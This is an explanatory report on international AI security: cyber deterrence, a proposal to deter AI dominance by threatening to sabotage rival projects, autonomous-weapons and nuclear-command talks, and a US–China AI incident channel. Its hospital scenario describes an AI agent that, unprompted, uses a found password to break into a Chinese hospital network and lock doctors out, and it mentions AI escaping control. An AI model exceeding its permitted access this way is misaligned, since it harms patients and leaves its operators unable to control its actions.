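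Even a victim that knows who attacked it may not punish the attacker much. Charging foreign officers rarely puts anyone in prison. Hacking back can use up a valuable exploit, and a much harsher response could start a war over an attack the public hardly noticed. Since 2018, American military hackers have relied less on threats and more on disrupting hostile groups inside foreign networks before those groups attack. This may stop particular operations, but the other side's defenders will see foreign intruders in their systems.

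Threats may have worked better against the worst attacks. The United States, Russia and China have had years to try a cyberattack that would cause mass casualties in one of the others, and none is publicly known to have done so. Fear of retaliation could explain this, but so could the lack of a direct war between them and the difficulty of causing that much harm by hacking. Nothing similar has restrained spying, which all three do constantly.

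### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some strategists want to use threats against AI development itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

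Hendrycks and colleagues start from superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at almost all intellectual tasks. A country that built it might invent weapons that overcame everyone else's nuclear deterrent. If the country lost control of it, everyone could die. Its rivals would be in mortal danger either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it is finished. Knowing this, no government should expect to win a race for dominance. The researchers think the leading AI powers are already roughly in this position, whether or not those powers recognise it.

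The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. If that made progress ten times as fast, ten years of development would take one. A rival might then have only months to respond.

The threatened sabotage would start small and become more violent if it failed:

- Spies read a developer's internal messages and learn how its project works.
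- Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, steal the model or make its chips fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack a data centre, its cooling or a nearby power plant.
- Armed forces strike the data centre or its power supply.
- The state widens the conflict by attacking many data centres or threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

Most of this is deterrence by denial, since sabotage keeps a state from getting what it wants. The last step adds punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because hacking is easy. They write that spying on most AI companies would take only a zero-day vulnerability in Slack or the iPhone.

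"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects the main alternatives to its proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It argues that a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify compliance. It also argues that satellites would detect a secret American crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, and that such a programme would invite a Chinese attack. MAIM can begin without a treaty, but the paper recommends that governments maintain it through understandings, such as an agreement not to fortify data centres. The model is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable.

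The proposal also depends on AI companies staying somewhat insecure. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists and disloyal employees, but they consider it unrealistic to keep out a superpower, because trying would take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. They regard theft by a rival state as less dangerous than public release, which would let any terrorist use the model. That ranking is defensible for biological weapons but less reassuring for cyberattacks, because the rival state is itself one of the likely attackers.

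### Whether the threat would hold

A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI improves a little at a time, and the same data centre can train a medical model one month and a military one the next. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. A nervous government could believe that very early and launch the kind of attack Karl Mueller warns about, one driven by a mistaken fear of falling behind.

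Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should make the steps of escalation common knowledge and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, so that no human inspector learned its secrets. But their escalation ladder describes how a state would respond, and a developer also needs to know what would provoke a response. Fully automated AI research comes closest to a clear threshold, though it would be hard for outsiders to tell when human researchers no longer mattered. Hendrycks and colleagues call setting thresholds a "wicked" problem, which needs constant adjustment and has no final solution.

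A state must also find the project it wants to sabotage. A frontier data centre is too large to hide today, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during those years. This argument is strong for projects that need enormous sites, but it weakens as more efficient training allows sites too small for satellites to spot. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help then, which assumes that states would let the inspectors in.

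Finding the site may not be enough, because a developer can keep copies of a half-trained model elsewhere and resume training from them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, which by Slayton's estimate delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. A state would have to sabotage the project repeatedly, while the developer learned from each attempt. Secret sabotage is also a weak threat, because if engineers mistake it for an ordinary bug, it slows the project but nobody realises they are being warned to stop.

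The most serious objection is that sabotage between nuclear powers could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the risk by having states prefer cyberattacks to missiles, build data centres far from cities, and tell each other in advance how escalation would proceed. Those steps would save lives in an attack, but expecting fewer deaths might also make a leader more willing to order one. Their plan includes attacks on power plants, which other states could see as a breach of the 2015 norm on infrastructure. Preparing for such attacks means getting into the other side's networks beforehand, and the American utilities that found Volt Typhoon in their systems could not tell what kind of attack the intrusion was preparing for.

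History gives some reason to doubt that states would carry out the threat. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme. It considered striking China's in the early 1960s but let China test a bomb in 1964. Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country could answer with nuclear weapons. Leaders have repeatedly let a rival gain a terrible weapon rather than go to war with a great power. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply, correctly, that hacking a training run is a much smaller step than bombing a reactor. The threat is therefore most believable for small attacks like hacking, but these would also do the least to stop a determined state.

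James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit the gains from an AI lead. If he is right, a government has less reason to risk war to avoid falling behind, which also casts doubt on the premise of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM makes most sense if superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence and leaders recognise this in time.

MAIM would not restrain everyday cyber operations even if it worked. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on controls on chips, models and users to deal with terrorists and criminals, because such people are less predictable than governments. They also advise states to improve their ability to hack AI projects. A government that followed this advice would have another reason to keep software flaws secret, including flaws in the phones and office programs that its own hospitals use.

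## How far have limits on autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command got?

Other governments can detect a lethal drone attack more easily than a stored exploit, because the drone leaves wreckage. States have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The United States and China have promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, but that promise does not specify how far AI may influence the decision.

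### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

Most states in the Geneva talks want to ban the most dangerous autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposes banning both weapons that behave unpredictably and those designed or used to target people directly, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Under the proposal in ICRC (2026), armed forces could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

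Warships already carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The ICRC's proposed rules would allow those guns but forbid a drone that searched a town for anyone who looked like a soldier.

The Geneva talks have centred on a narrower ban, which bdnews24 (2026) describes as covering weapons that do not comply with existing international law. Under that ban, the drone might be legal if its makers could show that it reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians.

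### What the experts agreed in September

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts mines and incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. So the experts did not have to settle whether the agreement would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

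The experts defined an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, finds this wording surprisingly broad. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered only a "functionally integrated" combination. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery fell outside that earlier definition, because the battery can fire without it. The new definition might cover any sensor or computer that could contribute to an attack. The chair told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

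The restrictions themselves became weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the removal of references to ethics and to weapons' design, development, predictability and reliability. Without the references to predictability and reliability, the text offers little support for the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

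Delegates also argued over wording, as a Korean peace campaigner who attended describes in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted to refer to a "group of specific targets", which an operator would have to identify in advance. The final text refers to "the specific group of targets". An operator might satisfy that by describing a type of person, such as anyone in khaki carrying a long object, and the weapon might then kill a farmer with a hoe.

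The other dispute was over the phrase "human judgment and control". The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted the word "control" to come first. Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to the machine, and China was among those that preferred the original order. The American wording prevailed, but Ireland and Norway got a sentence added that requires people to decide what the law demands and carry it out. For example, a commander might have to limit the area and the hours in which a drone can attack.

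### A vote in New York and a veto in Geneva

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times reports that 163 states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. The United States had voted for similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

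Such resolutions are not binding. The weapons convention can produce binding rules, but like the UN's cyber forum, it works by consensus. The resolution passed in New York despite five opponents, but any one of them that belongs to the convention could block a treaty mandate in Geneva. The convention's members last agreed to ban a weapon in 1995, when they prohibited blinding lasers.

The convention's five-yearly review conference opened on 16 November. Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate. No other state supported Russia's objection, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

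Governments came to the conference with different plans. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, while the conference chair suggested two years of talks on a binding one, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

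That report also says that Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave the legal status open, but IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Both could be right if France and Germany were willing to accept less than they had asked for.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

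| When | Proposed wording | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported this |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or perhaps only "consider and formulate" | All the main parts were now in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mostly restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions | It might no longer be binding |
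| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a binding agreement remains possible, but every member will still have a veto in 2028.

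### Who stopped the stronger mandate

Delegates in Geneva held no vote and did the final bargaining behind closed doors, so there is no tally of which delegations refused what. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition, but also says that the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules, which around 100 countries supported. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language and blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week.

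Diplomats told The Guardian, as cited in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, that Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith while the American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. Løvold agrees that Russia made the last objections, but he says the United States helped weaken the text earlier in the week.

These accounts are largely consistent. Russia blocked the word "negotiate", and the United States and Israel had made clear they did not want the binding treaty that negotiations might have produced. Because Russia refused, the United States never had to show whether it would have blocked the stronger text alone.

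### China's conditional support

The Chinese Foreign Ministry said in October 2025 that China supports negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", and that the weapons convention is the best place to discuss them. A year later, China abstained in New York. In Geneva, according to The Guardian, it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

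In a 2022 proposal, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn behaviour beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want, since few commanders would buy a weapon they could not switch off. China can therefore call for a treaty with little risk to its own programmes, especially while Russia and the United States are blocking one.

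### The military case for autonomy

An army that gives up autonomous weapons may lose to one that keeps them. Ukraine and Russia jam each other's radio signals, which can make a remotely piloted drone useless unless it can finish its attack alone. Autonomy also helps when too many missiles or drones are incoming for people to choose targets quickly enough. The Help Net Security opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) adds that such weapons can keep soldiers out of danger and strike military targets more precisely. It supports strict rules but rejects a complete ban.

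The United States argues that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. The ICRC replies that those laws do not adequately address a weapon whose user may not know exactly whom it will hit, or when and where.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators and other experts who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area and that its onboard AI had picked the target. Deliberately attacking civilians is plainly illegal, but it's harder to say who is guilty if the operators expected the drone to choose a different target.

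Experts disagree about how often this happens. Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes an earlier attack near Bakhmut in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants, and quotes a Ukrainian drone maker as saying that AI identified the targets. But IBTimes UK, citing the German news agency DPA, reports that experts say there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Part of the disagreement may be over what "fully" means, since people chose the area in both attacks. Outsiders also cannot easily tell from the wreckage whether an operator approved the final strike.

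### A treaty without the objectors

Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. After the convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, willing states negotiated their own treaty in 1997, and they did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters could now start talks through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can act without Russia's consent.

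Such a treaty could define the weapons clearly and discourage companies and banks from supporting their production, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties. The Guardian reported that South Korea, Japan and Turkey, which also develop AI weapons, preferred a non-binding agreement in Geneva.

Members may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. By February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had withdrawn from the landmine treaty, citing the danger from Russia. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face similar pressure to leave if they expected to fight an army that used such weapons.

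### Where AI could enter nuclear command

AI could be useful at every stage of nuclear command and control, but the dangers differ.

| Stage | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Spot a missile launch sooner in satellite and radar data | A convincing false alarm |
| Planning | Suggest targets and responses within minutes | Leaders follow advice they have no time to check |
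| Communication | Find a route for orders when links fail | An error or an intruder blocks or alters an order |
| Launch | Fire without a human decision | One mistake starts a nuclear war |

Warning systems made dangerous mistakes long before modern AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles heading from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

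A modern system might recognise that error, but developers can't train it on real nuclear missile attacks because there have been none. They have to use simulations and test launches, which may look quite different from a real attack. An officer who has seen the system be right for years might also be less willing than Petrov to overrule it.

Human control of nuclear launch is the easiest limit for states to promise because they give up the least. Leaders rarely want a machine to start a nuclear war without them, so they gain little by cheating and their rivals have less need to inspect. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack will kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its commanders were dead, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

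The promise also covers the smallest part of the problem. A president might have about ten minutes to respond to a missile warning. If AI produced the warning and the list of responses, the president would still make the decision, but would have little independent information to base it on.

### From Biden and Xi to Trump and Xi

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the warning and planning.

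Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. This was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders and a change for China, which had declined to endorse broader language on military AI at a summit in Seoul two months earlier. The statement did not define human control or cover warning systems.

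Agreement at the United Nations has been harder to reach. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command. More than 110 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised twice to maintain human control, so its vote can't be taken as a rejection of that principle. Nuclear-armed states often oppose resolutions in which other countries try to shape their nuclear policy.

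The latest understanding covers more than nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that superintelligence makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The Guardian reported from Geneva that the United States said only that the two presidents had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons.

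| Promise | What must stay human | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Which actions are critical |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's words | Some part of any military decision, or of major operations only | "Major", "involved" and which AI systems count |

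If the promise covers "any" military decision, it limits ordinary drones, but if it covers only "major" operations, the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would probably fall outside it, since one drone strike is hardly a major operation. Even the broader version might allow that attack, because people were involved in launching the drone. Being "involved" is also a weaker requirement than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised.

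This vagueness helps explain how the United States could agree with China on human involvement in the same week that it resisted a binding mandate in Geneva. A treaty would need definitions that lawyers could apply to particular weapons, but each president can accept Bessent's version without cancelling any programme.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments debated what commitments to make to each other, Anthropic tried to limit how the US government could use its AI model, Claude. The Pentagon had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to permit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement.

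The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to do either and that the law and its own policies already set the limits. It argued that commanders and elected officials should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that they could not depend on a supplier that might object during one. This is a serious argument in a democracy, because voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a president.

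Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them without people, and that doing so would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also argued that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do with data the government can legally buy.

The Pentagon and Anthropic even disagreed about nuclear defence. The *Washington Post* reported that a Pentagon official had asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

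On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. But the Pentagon's policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons, so OpenAI's restriction may permit some uses that Anthropic refused.

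Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California suspended Trump's order and one form of the supply-chain label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington, which was still considering the case, refused to suspend a second form of the label that rested on a different law. The rulings kept Anthropic out of new Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies. Even so, parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, were using Mythos 5 until the June export order cut them off.

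## What have the United States and China agreed about AI risks?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI risks and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Neither has accepted limits on the models it builds or on how its military and intelligence agencies use them. The talks and the channel are confidence-building measures, so their value depends on how officials use them when something goes wrong.

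### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Before 2026, the US and Chinese governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. It produced no concrete cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another.

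At the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the delegations discussed keeping the most powerful AI models from non-state actors, but the public result was more modest. China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) does not mention non-state actors.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI again at trade talks in New York on 20 September. The talks covered sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced an agreement. The table compares the White House's wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*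 (2026), with the text in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
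| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names matters less than it might seem because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the channel can be used before AI becomes smarter than people. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the term. Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, but continued to use "AI".

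The governments disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called them an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese negotiator may therefore see a shared testing standard as a first step towards wider rules, which his American counterpart has orders to avoid.

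China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a broader result, saying the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither the White House's passage on the dialogue nor the matching item in China's own list includes this promise.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging good practice would not oblige either country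 to test models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump told reporters the next day that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". He gave no details about their content or when they would be negotiated (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The leaders also shared an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

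There appears to be no public report of a formal first session of the dialogue, or of either government using the channel. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the November exchange promised in both texts. Bessent was still describing the channel in November as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it is safest to assume that it is not yet operating.

### What officials need before they can call

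Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that before the United States and China could warn each other about AI incidents, each would need to make its large AI companies report serious ones at home. Then the two governments would have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

Experts differ on that threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but might produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them. Chan's would produce few notices, and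 most would come after the damage had happened. The governments could use both thresholds, sending a routine written notice of any intrusion and telephoning when lives are at risk.

Another Brookings researcher, Melanie Sisson, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to use the channel to report an accident, and some reason to report criminals operating from its territory, but it will not report its own spies' operations.

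Each government also has to decide who will respond when the other makes contact. The Treasury has led the American side of the talks, but an official who negotiates tariffs is not the obvious person to handle an urgent question about a hospital's computers. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

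In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body to do this work. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Its working groups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists, and people from industry. The reviews may be the most useful part, because a government that gave a false explanation during a crisis would later have to defend it to engineers who had examined the damage.

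### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose a company in Ohio runs an AI agent to look for flaws in its own systems. The agent finds a maintenance firm's password and, without being told to, uses it to enter the network of a hospital group in Chengdu that employs the same firm. It changes the login server's settings, and doctors can no longer open patients' records. In a similar real case, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

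| Time since the failure | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Doctors switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere | Nobody at the company has noticed |
| 4 hours | The hospital reports the failure to the authorities | The agent is still running |
| 9 hours | Investigators trace the traffic to a rented American server | An engineer notices strange logins and stops the agent |
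| 12 hours | Officials suspect an American operation | Lawyers discuss what the company must disclose |
| 24 hours | An official calls Washington or accuses it in public | The government may still know nothing |

The times are invented, but the delay on the American side is realistic. Chinese rules normally give an organisation four hours to report a serious cyber incident, or one hour if it runs critical infrastructure. California gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a company in Ohio that only rents a model may have no duty under that law. Its lawyers might also advise it to stay silent, since reporting early could lead to lawsuits or a criminal investigation.

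The scenario goes best if the company tells the US government at hour nine and an American official calls Beijing straight away. The caller could give:

- the times of the intrusion and the network addresses the agent used;
- the passwords and settings it changed, so that the hospital can restore them;
- the minute at which the company stopped it;
- the name of an engineer who can help.

None of this reveals the model's parameters, the company's other customers or anything American intelligence knows about Chinese networks. If China discovers the intrusion first, its official can send only the times and addresses and ask whether an American company recognises them. That protects patients' records and hides most of what Chinese investigators can see.

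The call would be harder if the agent had got in through a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker didn't yet know about. The hospital would need to know about the flaw, but China's spies could then use it against others. The American official could recommend a temporary fix, such as disconnecting one service, tell the software's maker at the same time, and explain the flaw in full when the patch came out. But a Chinese official might reasonably suspect that the United States was holding back the details so its own spies could use the flaw. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

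The American caller would also have to persuade China that this was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A denial is weak evidence because a guilty government would issue one too. Suppose Chinese officials begin by thinking an accident and an attack equally likely. With invented figures, their estimate might change like this:

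| What Chinese officials observe | How often it follows an accident | How often it follows an attack | New probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 95% | 90% | 49% |
| An early call, full records and an end to the intrusion | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| No such call | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The last column is the attack figure divided by the sum of the accident and attack figures. The early call is persuasive because a real attacker who made it would have to abandon the operation and help repair the damage. Chinese investigators can also check some of the caller's claims themselves, such as when the traffic stopped.

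The bottom row shows a danger in having a channel. If Beijing expects an innocent government to call, it will take silence as a sign of guilt, even when the government is silent because a company in Ohio has not told anyone. Faster domestic reporting is therefore at least as important as the channel itself.

A state could still disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. It might hire a company, release an AI agent and then apologise. The excuse would become less believable each time, but it might work once, perhaps for an attack on a hospital during a crisis over Taiwan.

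### What earlier channels achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In August 1963, the two governments opened a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried written text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to translate accurately. Operators at both ends tested it every hour.

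The line was useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. An AI incident channel would have much the same purpose, but Johnson knew where his aircraft were going and why, whereas a president whose country's AI agent has broken into a hospital may know less about the incident than the engineer who switched the agent off.

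The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger, harassment between American and Soviet ships and aircraft that sometimes led to collisions. The two navies agreed to keep clear of one another, signal their intentions and stop aiming weapons at each other in mock attacks. Officers met every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common, although the agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had. But in 1988, two Soviet warships still deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

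In 1998 China and the United States signed a weaker maritime agreement, which provides for consultations. In 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and for hours afterwards Chinese officials did not answer calls from the American ambassador. The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a hotline. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Chinese ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for one.

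China has also suspended meetings to show displeasure. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, it suspended the accident-prevention meetings held under the 1998 agreement. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, after a 20-month gap when relations were especially poor.

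Godek and Elmgren still take the 1998 agreement as a model, arguing that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The record supports them in ordinary times. The two navies met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, and a military group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). But in September the armed forces had promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication only "as soon as possible", so even that older and better-understood problem remained unresolved.

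Beijing may find an AI channel more attractive than a military hotline. Chinese officials have long suspected that safety arrangements at sea help the United States patrol close to China's coast at less risk. AI accidents, however, could harm either country. If an American company's AI agent disrupted a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have a strong reason to call. It would have less reason to answer if a Chinese company's agent had harmed the United States, because the official taking the call might need permission from the country's leaders before admitting anything.

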